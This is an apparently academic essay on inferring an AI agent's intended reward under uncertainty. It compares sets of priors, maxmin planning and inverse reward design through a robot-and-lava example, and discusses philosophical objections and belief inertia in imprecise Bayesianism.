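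A reply in the same discussion raises a different difficulty. The utility function that leads an agent to behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions, so a function that suits a worst-case agent may look strange to people. For example, a designer who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that lava does 100 units of damage might accept the risk to save 3 steps. A maxmin robot that considers the damage possible would cross only if the damage were less than 3 units. To make the robot copy her choice, an inference method would have to set the damage below 3 units, a figure she would reject. This is a problem for any method that relies on people to check what the system has inferred. The questioner replied that if a system learned people's preferences well, including their preferences between gambles, its utility function should make sense to them.

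### Values inferred from the user's computation

Kosoy's own proposals for inferring values rely on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory that she developed with Alex Appel. In the standard picture, an agent's hypotheses predict its own observations. Kosoy told Filan that this makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, the robot might seriously consider that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. This rule is a short addition to a hypothesis about the robot's observations, but it would be a bizarre exception in a description of the whole universe.

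A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside and also describes the results of computations. One can then derive which programs the universe is running. The agent knows its own source code, so it looks for places where that code is running and expects to see the inputs that the code receives there.

An agent that can find itself in this way might also find its user. In Kosoy's PreDCA proposal, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, the AI looks for agents whose choices determined whether the AI would exist, works out which of them is its user, and infers what that user wants from the program she runs. Roughly, if $G$ is the user's program, a utility function $U$ gets the probability

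$$\Pr(U)\ \propto\ \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[\pi\text{ does at least as well as }G\text{ by the standard of }U\big]},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$, and $\xi$ is a reference distribution over policies. The formula favours simple goals that the user is unusually good at achieving. Suppose that one policy in 1,000 does as well as the user under a first utility function, and one in 10 under a second. The first is then 100 times as likely as the second, before allowing for simplicity. If its description is 5 bits longer, that reduces the ratio by a factor of 32, to about 3. Kosoy later developed the proposal under the name physicalist superimitation, since the AI adopts the user's goals but can pursue them more capably than she can.

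This is a more ambitious response to the lava problem than any set of priors. Inverse reward design gives no information about the lava weight because no behaviour in training depends on it. But a person's program determines what she would do in situations she has never met, including how she would answer a question about lava. If the AI knew the program, it would have evidence about the lava weight even if the designer had never thought about lava.

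In practice, the AI would have to infer the program from limited observations of a person, and many programs that fit everything she has done so far would imply different things about lava. The proposal also still needs a prior over what the user wants. The one it offers, $2^{-K(U)}$, is principled, but it depends on the language used to describe utility functions. The result also depends on the choice of $\xi$, which determines what counts as unusually good performance.

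### The monotonicity objection

Infra-Bayesian physicalism originally also restricted what an agent could want. Its monotonicity principle required, roughly, that running more computations never make the universe worse in the agent's view. Kosoy has called the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

She illustrates the principle with an agent that cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe can contain neither experience, either one alone, or both. Under the principle, a universe with neither must be the worst case and a universe with both must be the best. Even an agent that finds the green room unbearable can't rank being in it below having no experience. More generally, the principle implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that creating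 another, disconnected world can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants are.

This is a serious problem for inferring values. Many people think some lives are worse than no life, and a system restricted to monotonic utility functions could not represent that view however much it learned about them. It would have to attribute some other preference to them and act on it. Kosoy considered several ways to avoid the problem, but said that each meant accepting something philosophically strange.

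A later version of the theory, non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism, drops the principle, so an agent can rank the green room below no experience at all. The AI can therefore attribute a wider range of values to its user, but its choice among them depends more on the prior over utility functions.

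## Whether a set removes the arbitrary choice or moves it

A designer who can't justify choosing 2 per cent over 4 per cent as the chance that lava does harm can give her robot a set of priors that includes both. But she must then decide where the set ends, and training data without lava give her no more reason to stop at 4 per cent than at 5. Critics conclude that using a set only moves the arbitrary choice from the prior to the boundary of the set. They can also argue mathematically that a maxmin agent often behaves exactly like an agent with a single prior, or even with a single reward function.

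### The least favourable prior

For each prior in the set, some policy earns the highest expected reward. The least favourable prior is the one for which that highest reward is lowest. The minimax theorem connects it to the maxmin rule:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ E_p[w\cdot\mu(\pi)]\;=\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ \max_\pi\ E_p[w\cdot\mu(\pi)].$$

On the left, the agent picks a policy and then faces the worst prior for it, while on the right it learns the prior before picking a policy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves that if there are finitely many states of the world, the losses are bounded, and the set of priors is closed and convex, then the two sides are equal and a least favourable prior exists. If the agent can also randomise over a finite number of options, a maxmin policy exists too. The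 paper extends the equality to infinitely many states under conditions that the lava example meets when the lava weight lies in a closed, bounded interval.

The maxmin policy is therefore optimal for the least favourable prior. Let $v$ be the common value of the two sides. The maxmin policy earns at least $v$ under every prior in the set, including the least favourable one, and no policy earns more than $v$ under that prior.

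Suppose the mean lava weight $m$ ranges from $-10$ to $10$. The best achievable reward is $-8$ if $m \le -3$ and $-5+m$ otherwise. Every prior with a mean at or below $-3$ is therefore least favourable, and the safe route is optimal under all of them. If the means ranged only from $-2$ to $2$, the least favourable priors would be those with a mean of $-2$, and the robot would cross.

On this trip, a maxmin robot takes the same route as a Bayesian robot that is sure lava has a weight of $-3$ or worse. A critic can say the designer chose a pessimistic prior without admitting it.

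However, the least favourable prior doesn't always determine what the agent should do. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of someone who guesses which of two outcomes will occur and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. If the set contains every prior, the least favourable one gives the outcomes even odds. Every way of guessing is optimal under that prior, but only tossing a fair coin keeps the expected loss at one half whatever the true odds are.

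The same thing happens with the earlier pair of shortcuts across lava and ice, where the designer likes one terrain exactly as much as she dislikes the other. The least favourable prior has a mean of zero for both terrains. A Bayesian robot with this prior would be indifferent between the shortcuts, but the maxmin rule requires the robot to choose by tossing a coin.

### A single pessimistic reward

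For features that never appeared in training, the equivalence is often even closer. Suppose the weight of each feature $k$ can lie anywhere between $\ell_k$ and $u_k$, whatever the other weights are. (For a feature whose weight the robot knows, the two bounds are equal.) Let $\mu_k(\pi)$ be the average count of feature $k$ under policy $\pi$, which can't be negative if it counts steps or cells. The worst case for each feature is then its lower bound:

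$$\min_{w}\ \sum_k w_k\,\mu_k(\pi)\;=\;\sum_k \ell_k\,\mu_k(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary value of the policy under the reward function with weights $\ell$. Maxmin planning is therefore the same as planning with one reward function that sets every weight to its lower bound. The upper bounds have no effect, which is why the robot ignores the pot of gold.

The same weights $\ell$ work for every policy on every map. A designer who gives her robot the interval from $-10$ to $10$ for lava gets the same behaviour as if she had written $-10$ in the designed reward. If she had thought of lava, she could have written $-10$ without any theory of imprecise probability. The set adds only a default for features she didn't think of. She still has to choose that default, and $-10$ is no better supported than a prior mean of $-10$.

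This result holds whenever the set of mean rewards contains one member that is lowest in every weight at once, even if the weights aren't fully independent. The lava and ice weights don't meet this condition, because the reward function with the lowest weight on lava has the highest weight on ice.

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result. They start with a known "nominal" reward function and a set of possible errors in it. When the dynamics are known, planning for the worst error in the set is equivalent to planning with the nominal reward minus a penalty that depends on the policy. If the error for each action has its own symmetric interval, the penalty for an action is half the width of its interval, which gives the lower bound again. If the errors in each state lie in a ball of radius $\alpha$, the penalty is

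$$\alpha\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_a \pi(a)^2},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$. This penalty is smaller for an agent that spreads its choices.

The shape of the set therefore matters as well as its size. Suppose the two routes are single actions with nominal rewards of $-8$ and $-5$, and each reward could be wrong by up to 10. If the errors are independent, the worst cases are $-18$ and $-15$, and the robot always takes the shortcut. If the errors lie in a ball of radius 10, so that they can't both reach 10 at once, the robot takes the shortcut only 61 per cent of the time. A designer who settles on 10 still has to choose between an interval for each reward and a ball.

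The equivalence can save computing time. On a five-by-five maze where both the rewards and the dynamics were uncertain, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with penalties and in 54.8 seconds by searching for the worst case at each step, and both methods gave the same values. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving away from an earlier one, and Derman and colleagues also show that one common penalty of this kind, based on relative entropy, amounts to planning for the worst case in a set of rewards. This set depends on the policy, so it is hard to read as a description of what anyone believes.

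### The choice of a reference point

The lower-bound result assumes that a route without lava has a lava count of zero. But since the evidence doesn't fix a zero point for the reward, the planner can measure feature counts from any reference point $c$. Suppose each weight lies within $h_k$ of a central value $m_k$. Then

$$\min_w\ w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-c)\;=\;m\cdot(\mu(\pi)-c)\;-\;\sum_k h_k\,\lvert\mu_k(\pi)-c_k\rvert .$$

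If the interval for an unseen feature is symmetric around zero, the first term vanishes for that feature and only the penalty remains. The agent loses $h_k$ for every unit by which its count differs from the reference count, in either direction.

With lava weights from $-10$ to $10$ and a reference count of zero, crossing one lava cell incurs a penalty of 10, so the robot goes around the lava. If the reference is a route that crosses one lava cell, avoiding the lava incurs the penalty, so the robot crosses. The robot switches routes at a reference count of 0.35. Its set of priors is the same in each case, so the reference point alone determines the route.

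Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem in their inverse reward design planner. In an appendix, they describe a choice between two actions. If the planner subtracts the second action's features from both, the second action is worth zero under every reward function in its sample. The agent then picks the second action unless every one of those reward functions favours the first. They call this "clearly undesirable" because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. They tried three reference points.

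The first is the initial state, whose features they set to zero. The robot then tends to stay where it is when its reward estimates vary a lot. That seems sensible if it starts on ordinary floor, but a robot that starts on lava would treat leaving the lava as the risky option.

The second is the average feature counts that the designed reward produced in training. When the robot is unsure about a feature's weight, it tries to match that feature's training count. It therefore avoids lava, which has a training count of zero, but it also tries to reproduce the training counts of any other features it is unsure about.

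The third is different for each sampled reward function $w_i$:

$$c_i=\log\int \exp\big(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi ,$$

where the integral runs over all trajectories. This compares a trajectory with everything else the robot could do under the same reward function. When one trajectory is far better than the rest, $c_i$ is close to that trajectory's reward, so the rule behaves much like minimax regret. With only the two routes and lava weights of $-10$ and $10$, the worst case is about $-7$ for the shortcut and $-13$ for the safe route. These are the regrets from the earlier calculation with a minus sign, and the robot crosses. With a reference count of zero lava, it would have gone round.

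In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the training counts. They suggest this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones available in training. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. That is reasonable, but the designer then has to know something about the new situation before she can choose, and the proposal was meant for situations she hadn't foreseen.

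*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a reference policy instead of a reference point. Its set contains every reward function that has a correlation of $r$ with the designed reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If the designed reward is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, the worst-case advantage of a policy over the reference policy is proportional to

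$$r\,E_\pi[\tilde R]\;-\;\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-E_\pi[\tilde R]^2}\,,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the rescaled designed reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits depart from those of the reference policy. The worst case again amounts to a penalty for departing from a reference.

The penalty for an action depends on how often the reference policy takes it. If whole routes count as single actions, a policy that always takes one route has a $\chi^2$ of 99 when the reference policy takes that route one time in 100, and 9,999 when it takes it one time in 10,000. If the reference policy never takes the route, the correlation puts no limit on the route's reward, and the adversary can make it arbitrarily bad. So a robot will never cross lava if its reference policy never touches it, however large the saving and however well the designed reward correlates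 with the intended one elsewhere.

### How to decide the size of the set

Researchers have several ways of bounding a set of priors or rewards. Each method has at least one free parameter.

| Method | What the set contains | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | mixtures of a base prior with any other distribution, which has weight $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$, the base prior, the range of possible weights |
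| Relative-entropy ball | distributions within a relative entropy of $\eta$ from a base prior | $\eta$, the base prior |
| Posterior mass | the most probable hypotheses, up to a total probability of $\beta$ | $\beta$, the prior |
| Proxy correlation | rewards with correlation $r$ to the designed reward | $r$, the reference policy |
| Conformal set | values that fit the pattern of past cases | the coverage level, the choice of past cases |

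Contamination is the simplest way to build a set of priors. The lower expectation of a quantity $f$ is $(1-\varepsilon)E_p[f]+\varepsilon\min f$, where $p$ is the base prior. Suppose the base prior treats lava as harmless and the lowest possible weight is $-100$. The lowest mean in the set is $-100\varepsilon$, so the robot crosses if $\varepsilon$ is below 3 per cent. If the lowest possible weight is $-1{,}000$, it crosses only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.3 per cent. The designer has to choose both $\varepsilon$ and the lowest possible weight, and observations in a lava-free environment don't help with either choice.

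For the second method, the relative entropy of a distribution $q$ from the base prior $p$ is $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$. If the base prior gives lava a 2 per cent chance of having weight $-100$, the robot changes its route once the set includes a prior that puts this chance at 3 per cent. That happens at $\eta=0.0022$, and few people would have an opinion about whether that value is large or small.

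The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent therefore set the size of the set by asking how often someone with a realistic amount of data would mistake one of the alternative models for the base model. A model that the data would quickly rule out doesn't need to be in the set. Suppose a statistician has records of 100 comparable terrains and has to judge from the number of harmful ones whether the true rate is 2 or 3 per cent. The better-fitting rate will be the wrong one about 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 records, this falls to about 15 per cent. A designer who wants to guard against any model with an error rate above 20 per cent would include the 3 per cent prior in the first case but not in the second.

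This improves on picking $\eta$ by intuition, although somebody still has to choose the 20 per cent. It also works only for quantities on which data exist. With no records of lava or anything comparable, the statistician can only guess, so the error rate is 50 per cent for every alternative and the test excludes none of them.

Choosing the set by posterior mass seems to tie it more closely to the evidence, since the evidence changes which hypotheses are most probable. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses this method, and the number of samples plays a similar role in the inverse reward design planner. For lava, though, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the set is a piece of the prior it was supposed to replace.

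The correlation $r$ is in principle a fact about the designer's reward, so someone could estimate it by asking her to judge a sample of what the reference policy does. But even if she judged every case, the correlation would describe only the states the reference policy visits.

Conformal sets come closest to avoiding a prior. Suppose the designer has revealed the weights she gives to 19 other terrains that were once unfamiliar. If lava is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ranking of the 20 is equally likely, the chance that lava is the worst is 1 in 20. The lowest of the 19 weights is therefore a lower bound on lava's weight with 95 per cent probability, whatever the distribution of weights. The robot crosses if that lowest weight is $-2$.

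The guarantee depends on assuming that lava is exchangeable with the other terrains, which data on those terrains can't confirm. Few people would accept that assumption if the 19 terrains were kinds of gravel, sand and paving. The bound also doesn't account for how bad things could be in the remaining 5 per cent of cases. Given a chosen error rate, Hansen and Sargent's test and the conformal method both let data determine the bound when the new case resembles the old ones. Both fail on lava, as reward inference does, because the robot has met nothing like it before.

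### Is a boundary as arbitrary as a number?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem. Joyce defends sets by arguing that a precise credence commits people to definite opinions and to "very specific inductive policies" that their evidence doesn't support. The hierarchical prior in the earlier lava example committed the robot to such a policy. It more than doubled the robot's estimate for lava because of one harmful terrain, though nobody had evidence that it should.

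Carr replies that the choice of a set is arbitrary too. She uses an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No single number seems right for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. But Carr asks why the right answer would be the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001.

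She considers several ways out. A defender of sets could say that the evidence permits many different intervals. But a defender of precise credences can equally say that it permits many different numbers, so this gives sets no advantage. It also raises the question of where the permitted intervals end. Or the defender could insist on the widest interval, from 0 to 1, whenever the objective chances are unknown. People hardly ever know objective chances, however, so they would have no opinion about almost anything. In the lava example, a robot that allowed every chance of harm from 0 to 1 would never cross unfamiliar ground to save a few steps. (A third way out, which lets membership of the set come in degrees, leads back to a single prior by the argument described earlier.)

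Carr's argument is convincing against the claim that the evidence requires one particular set. The maxmin rule doesn't weaken the argument, because a maxmin robot is exactly as sensitive to the boundary of its set as a Bayesian robot is to its single estimate. The maxmin robot changes its route when the highest chance of harm in its set passes 3 per cent, just as the Bayesian robot does when its estimate passes that threshold.

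The objection is weaker against rules that leave options unranked. Suppose the chance of harm ranges from $a$ to $b$. The robot crosses if $b$ is below 3 per cent, goes round if $a$ is above 3 per cent, and otherwise asks the designer. If the boundary is slightly wrong, the robot will most likely ask an unnecessary question, or fail to ask one when the routes are nearly equal. The boundary is still arbitrary, but its exact position matters less as long as the robot has someone to ask.

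Walley distinguished two readings of a set of priors. It may describe an agent's beliefs completely, or it may record them incompletely because someone stopped asking questions. Carr notes that Walley more or less concedes that the first reading requires discriminations as fine as those of a precise theory. She sets the second aside because it concerns what others know about a person's beliefs, not what the person ought to believe. But the second reading is the natural one for reward inference. The robot's set can record what the designer has told it about her values so far, and the set's boundary then shows where her answers stopped.

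### Moving between a number and a set

If neither a precise credence nor a set is uniquely right, can an agent switch between them? Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that, without new evidence, it is irrational to move from a precise credence to a wider set that contains it, but permissible to move from a set to any one of its members.

Theories that score beliefs by their distance from the truth face a problem. In one example, Delia has a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets, which is what her evidence supports, but she would enjoy believing in it. On one natural way of scoring sets, the interval from 0 to 1 is no less accurate than 0.1, so she may adopt the interval. A credence of 0.9 is no less accurate than the interval, so she may then adopt that, even though she has learned nothing.

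Builes and colleagues block the first step by judging beliefs through the guesses they allow. Between two claims, a guess is forbidden only if the person is more confident in the other claim. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in rain and has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. She must guess heads. If she widened her credence to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, she would be allowed to guess rain, which by her current credence is more likely to be wrong. Widening never rules out a bad guess and sometimes permits one, so she has a reason not to widen.

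Narrowing an interval to a single credence is different, because a person with the interval would have a reason to keep it only if every credence in it implied that she would guess better by doing so. The credence she is considering doesn't imply this, so she has no such reason. They compare the situation to an evening out with two friends. A friend who is happy with anything can let a fussy friend choose the activity, but the fussy friend has good reason not to let the other choose.

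This asymmetry is a problem for both sides. If a designer already has a precise credence that her evidence supports, she has a reason not to replace it with a set just to look modest. But if she starts with a set, she may pick any number in it without a reason, which is the arbitrary choice the set was supposed to avoid.

Builes and colleagues reply to the worry that narrowing the set could justify reckless behaviour. They point out that narrowing never makes a forbidden act permissible if the rule forbids an act only when every member of the set forbids it. E-admissibility has this property, but the maxmin rule doesn't. A maxmin robot with mean lava weights from $-10$ to $10$ must go round the lava, but if it narrows the set to a mean of zero, it must cross. A maxmin agent that is free to narrow its set can therefore choose its route, so the designer would need a separate rule against narrowing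 without evidence.

### Two defences of imprecision

Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* starts with a friend who says that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. This precision is silly, but the friend could defend it with the usual arguments for precise credences, such as that dropping digits throws away information or exposes the friend to a series of losing bets. Clifton thinks most people will find these arguments unconvincing here. If so, they already accept some imprecision, and the remaining question is how much to accept.

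His readers raised two objections. The first was that precise credences, like having an opinion about every hypothesis, are a standard for ideal reasoners that ordinary people need only approximate. The second was that 0.5 and 0.50496847 are equally precise as estimates and almost equally accurate. On this view, the longer figure sounds silly because it suggests that the extra digits matter, or that new evidence would barely change the speaker's estimate.

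The second objection explains the example well. It helps less with the lava case, where the difference between 2 and 4 per cent determines the route. Clifton's argument doesn't settle that case either, because someone can agree that eight digits are absurd and still hold that the designer should act on her best guess to the nearest per cent. He concludes that the remaining question is how imprecise to be, which again raises Carr's question about the boundary.

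In *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni finds it compelling that people shouldn't narrow their beliefs arbitrarily, but argues that even someone who doesn't mind arbitrariness has no reason to treat precision as the default. Such a person is free to hold any coherent beliefs they find themselves with. If they compare two options and find that they have no preference, an incomplete ranking may be the most accurate description of their state of mind.

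This state is different from indifference. If the shortcut became one step shorter, a designer who had been indifferent between it and the safe route would now prefer it, but a designer who has no idea what she thinks of lava might still have no preference.

DiGiovanni admits that he has nothing more to say to people who don't react this way. That limits how far the argument applies to an artificial agent, which has whatever beliefs its designer builds into it. But the argument still shows that a designer who chooses a single prior must also defend that choice.

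### What a set can do that a prior can't

The objection that a set only moves the arbitrary choice is strongest if some single prior would always produce the same behaviour as the set. For a maxmin agent, such a prior exists when the weights have independent intervals and the counts are non-negative, but it may not exist when the weights are linked.

The lava and ice example can be extended to two maps, one where the only shortcut crosses lava and one where it crosses ice. A maxmin robot takes the safe route on both. A Bayesian robot with a mean lava weight of $m$ avoids the lava only if $m$ is at or below $-3$ and avoids the ice only if $m$ is at or above $3$, so no single mean makes it avoid both. The least favourable prior depends on the map, so a set of priors can produce a cautious policy that maximising expected reward under a single prior over these weights cannot.

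The least favourable prior also depends on the type of decision. Grünwald and Dawid show that the maximum entropy prior is least favourable for a forecaster whose score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. For lava weights between $-10$ and $10$, that prior has a mean of zero, whereas the least favourable priors for choosing a route have means of $-3$ or lower, so no single prior is least favourable for both decisions.

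A designer may also find a bound easier to defend than a probability, because she can often say what the worst outcome would be without knowing how likely it is. If lava can do nothing worse than destroy the robot, and she would give up 1,000 steps to save the robot, then $-1{,}000$ is a defensible lower bound. To defend a mean, she would have to know the chance that lava destroys robots. A correct lower bound also stays correct if she lowers it to be more cautious, whereas a correct mean does not.

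Comparisons can also supply bounds. Builes and colleagues treat a set as containing exactly the probability distributions that agree with the comparisons a person is prepared to make. Suppose the designer thinks a weight of $-100$ for lava is less likely than rolling a double six, and is sure that lava is otherwise harmless. The chance of a double six is 1 in 36, or 2.8 per cent, so the lowest mean weight in the set is $-2.8$ and the robot crosses. If she will only say that harm is less likely than rolling a six with one die, the lowest mean is $-16.7$ and the robot goes round. In both cases, the bound comes from a judgement she actually made, and she doesn't have to invent answers to questions she can't answer.

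However, a robot with a lower bound of $-1{,}000$ won't cross one cell of unfamiliar ground to save 999 steps. To let it cross one to save 3 steps, the designer has to be confident that the mean weight is above $-3$, and she has no more evidence for that than she had for a precise prior. The easily justified bounds are wide, and they are useful when the robot can do its job while avoiding everything unfamiliar. When it can't, she has to make a judgement about lava that is about as hard to defend as the prior she was trying to avoid.

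## Whether an agent with a set of priors can learn

A wide set of priors would matter little if evidence soon narrowed it. The robot could treat new terrain cautiously at first and relax as it found out what the designer minds. Some sets allow this, but others stay as wide as they started, however much relevant evidence arrives. This is the problem of belief inertia. (Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect known as dilation, but that is mainly a problem for consistent choice.)

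### Learning from repeated cases

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a hierarchical prior, that the designer tells the robot which other unfamiliar terrains are harmful, and the robot assumes that the same unknown chance of harm applies to lava. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors for this problem. Each has a mean $t$ and a strength $s$. After $k$ harmful terrains out of $n$, the probability that the next one is harmful is

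$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}.$$

The prior therefore counts for as much as $s$ earlier terrains, a fraction $t$ of them harmful.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, in its two-outcome case, fixes the prior's strength $s$ and allows every prior mean between 0 and 1. Before any evidence, the probability of harm ranges from 0 to 1. After $k$ harmful cases out of $n$, it ranges from $k/(n+s)$ to $(k+s)/(n+s)$. If 8 terrains out of 10 were harmful, the range is 0.67 to 0.83 with $s=2$, and 0.40 to 0.90 with $s=10$. The width of the range is $s/(n+s)$, which shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

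*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) gives the reasons for allowing every mean. An agent that knows nothing should treat the possible outcomes alike, and its probability for an outcome shouldn't depend on how finely it divides up the alternatives. A uniform prior violates the second requirement, because it gives harm a probability of 1/2 if the outcomes are "harmful" and "harmless", but 1/3 if they are "harmful", "harmless" and "beneficial". Only allowing the full range of means from 0 to 1 meets both requirements.

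The choice of $s$ is harder to justify, and it has a large effect. If a harmful terrain again has a weight of $-100$, a maxmin robot crosses once the highest probability of harm is below 3 per cent. If every terrain so far was harmless, the robot crosses after observing 33 of them with $s=1$, 65 with $s=2$ and 324 with $s=10$.

One argument for $s=2$ is that the range then always includes the observed frequency and the estimates from two standard single priors, the uniform prior (which has strength 2) and Jeffreys' prior (strength 1). But this only shows that the set covers some popular answers. Fixing $s$ also commits the agent to an opinion about how much the terrains resemble each other. With $s=2$, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 1/3 that one of the next two terrains is harmful and the other harmless. With $s=10$, the limit is 45 per cent. The agent needs this opinion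 to learn, even though it has no opinion about whether the next terrain is harmful. Piatti and colleagues, following Walley, call this state near-ignorance.

If the designer tries to avoid that opinion by allowing every value of $s$, the range stays at 0 to 1 whatever the evidence, because for any record of past cases, some priors are strong enough to outweigh it.

### Priors too stubborn to move

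In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder discusses a coin of unknown bias that lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. If the set contains every prior over the bias, the probability of heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 1, even though the flips look like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair.

Joyce, whose defence of sets Vallinder criticises, accepts this result. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how the flips should change their opinion. He mentions a possible remedy without endorsing it. The agent could exclude priors that rule out a whole interval of biases and priors whose initial probability of heads is too close to 0 or 1.

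Vallinder proves that this remedy fails. Suppose the agent keeps only priors whose initial probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them is the Beta prior with mean 0.85 and strength 6,000. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, it still gives heads a probability of $(500+5{,}100)/7{,}000=0.8$. Stronger priors can end up anywhere else between 0.1 and 0.9, so the range never narrows. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of a Beta distribution's two parameters, but this restricts only the mean, so the same theorem applies. Limiting the strength to at most $s$ does work, and it gives the same range as the imprecise Dirichlet model.

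A defender of sets of priors could reply that stubborn priors are a problem for Bayesians too. Vallinder answers that a Bayesian with a single stubborn prior eventually learns the coin's bias, since enough flips will outweigh a prior of any fixed strength. An agent with the set never does, because however many flips it sees, the set contains a prior stubborn enough to outweigh them.

### From one coin to most beliefs

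Vallinder argues that inertia can't be confined to cases like a strange coin, where an agent might tolerate it, if the reason for using sets of priors is that belief should never go beyond the evidence. On that view, an agent's set must include every prior compatible with what it knows, which is almost every prior before it has learned anything.

He considers several principles that might exclude some of them. Under one, an agent who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt it as their own probability. But the agent can't use this principle to work out which chances are likely, so the initial range remains 0 to 1. Deferring to experts has the same limitation. Physical symmetry seems more promising, since a balanced coin has an even chance of heads. But to use symmetry, the agent must already be confident that the time of day and the size of the coin make no difference, and its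 confidence in any physical theory also starts with a range of 0 to 1.

The agent could narrow the range by learning the chance directly, but people usually estimate chances from frequencies, and inertia prevents the agent from doing that. Vallinder concludes that such an agent's probability for any claim will range from 0 to 1 unless its evidence logically entails or rules out the claim. Even after crossing ordinary floor thousands of times, a robot built this way would be no surer about the next stretch of it than about lava, so under the maxmin rule it would treat every step as a possible disaster.

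The argument depends on requiring the set to include *all* the priors that fit the evidence. Vallinder accepts that an agent can learn with a set that isn't held to this requirement, and Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, holds that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of such sets. A designer can choose one of these sets for her robot, but she then has to leave out priors that no evidence excludes, so she can't defend the set as never going beyond the evidence.

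### Ways to restore learning

Joyce keeps the principle and accepts that an agent won't learn in cases of deep ignorance. That may be tolerable for a philosopher describing ideal belief, but a robot that encounters new terrain every day needs to learn about it.

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, denies that the problem arises. He regards sets of probabilities as imperfect models of beliefs that are really vague, and argues that an agent with no evidence about a claim should have no degree of belief in it, so there is no initial range from 0 to 1 to get stuck. He admits that this rests on a principle he doesn't defend, that the character of a belief should match the character of the evidence. He also doesn't say what the belief should be once a little evidence arrives. A programmer can't use this reply, because she has to give the robot some initial state and some rule for changing it.

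Lyon also examines sets in which some members can belong to a greater degree than others. Evidence can shift these degrees towards the better-supported probabilities even while the outer limits of the set's range stay at 0 and 1, and he thinks it would be odd to deny that this is learning. But if the degrees start out equal, they never shift in the required way, and any unequal starting degrees are arbitrary.

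Moss (2021), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes restricting the set as a whole, whereas philosophers usually apply a rule for single priors to each member separately. A global rule could, for example, forbid any set whose range of probabilities for the next flip would be as wide after 1,000 flips as before. No single prior breaks this rule on its own, so adopting the rule means giving up the idea that every prior that fits the evidence belongs in the set. Many sets would satisfy the rule, so the agent would still have to choose one.

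Another option is to change the update rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to drop any prior that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. This works well for the coin, because the stubborn prior with mean 0.85 gave exactly 500 heads a probability below $10^{-100}$, whereas a uniform prior gave it about one in a thousand. Vallinder objects that, with a fixed threshold, the order in which evidence arrives can affect which priors are kept, and that sometimes none will be. The proposal does not help with lava, because two priors that differ only about lava give the training evidence the same probability.

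### Learning about something nobody observes

In the examples so far, the agent sees each outcome directly, but an agent learning the intended reward has only imperfect evidence about it, such as a designed reward, observed behaviour or an answer to a question.

Piatti and colleagues show that an agent with a set of priors may learn nothing when its observations can be wrong. Suppose a researcher wants to know what proportion of a population is ill and has only the results of a medical test with known error rates. She uses the imprecise Dirichlet model with a fixed $s$, which would let her learn well if she could observe directly who is ill. If the test can give both false positives and false negatives, however rarely, her probabilities that the next person is ill still range from 0 to 1 after any number of results.

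This is because the set contains priors that give the hypothesis that everyone is ill a probability arbitrarily close to 1. With a perfect test, a single negative result rules out that hypothesis. With a test that misses illness 1 per cent of the time, ten negative results in a row have a probability of $10^{-20}$ if everyone is ill. But under a prior that gives all other possibilities a combined probability of only $10^{-30}$, the probability that everyone is ill stays close to 1 even after those results. For any larger number of negative results, the set contains a more extreme prior for which the same is true.

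The theorem covers any near-ignorant set. Suppose the evidence has a positive probability under every hypothesis, and that probability varies continuously across hypotheses. Then if a quantity's expected values across the set of priors initially covered its full range, they still do after the evidence is taken into account. With a single prior, by contrast, a test with a one-in-a-million error rate is practically as good as a perfect one. Piatti and colleagues report that learning became possible again in preliminary experiments once they removed the most extreme priors, but they had no principled way to decide how many to remove. They also point out that people have used the imprecise Dirichlet model successfully by treating imperfect observations as perfect, a success they regard as unexplained.

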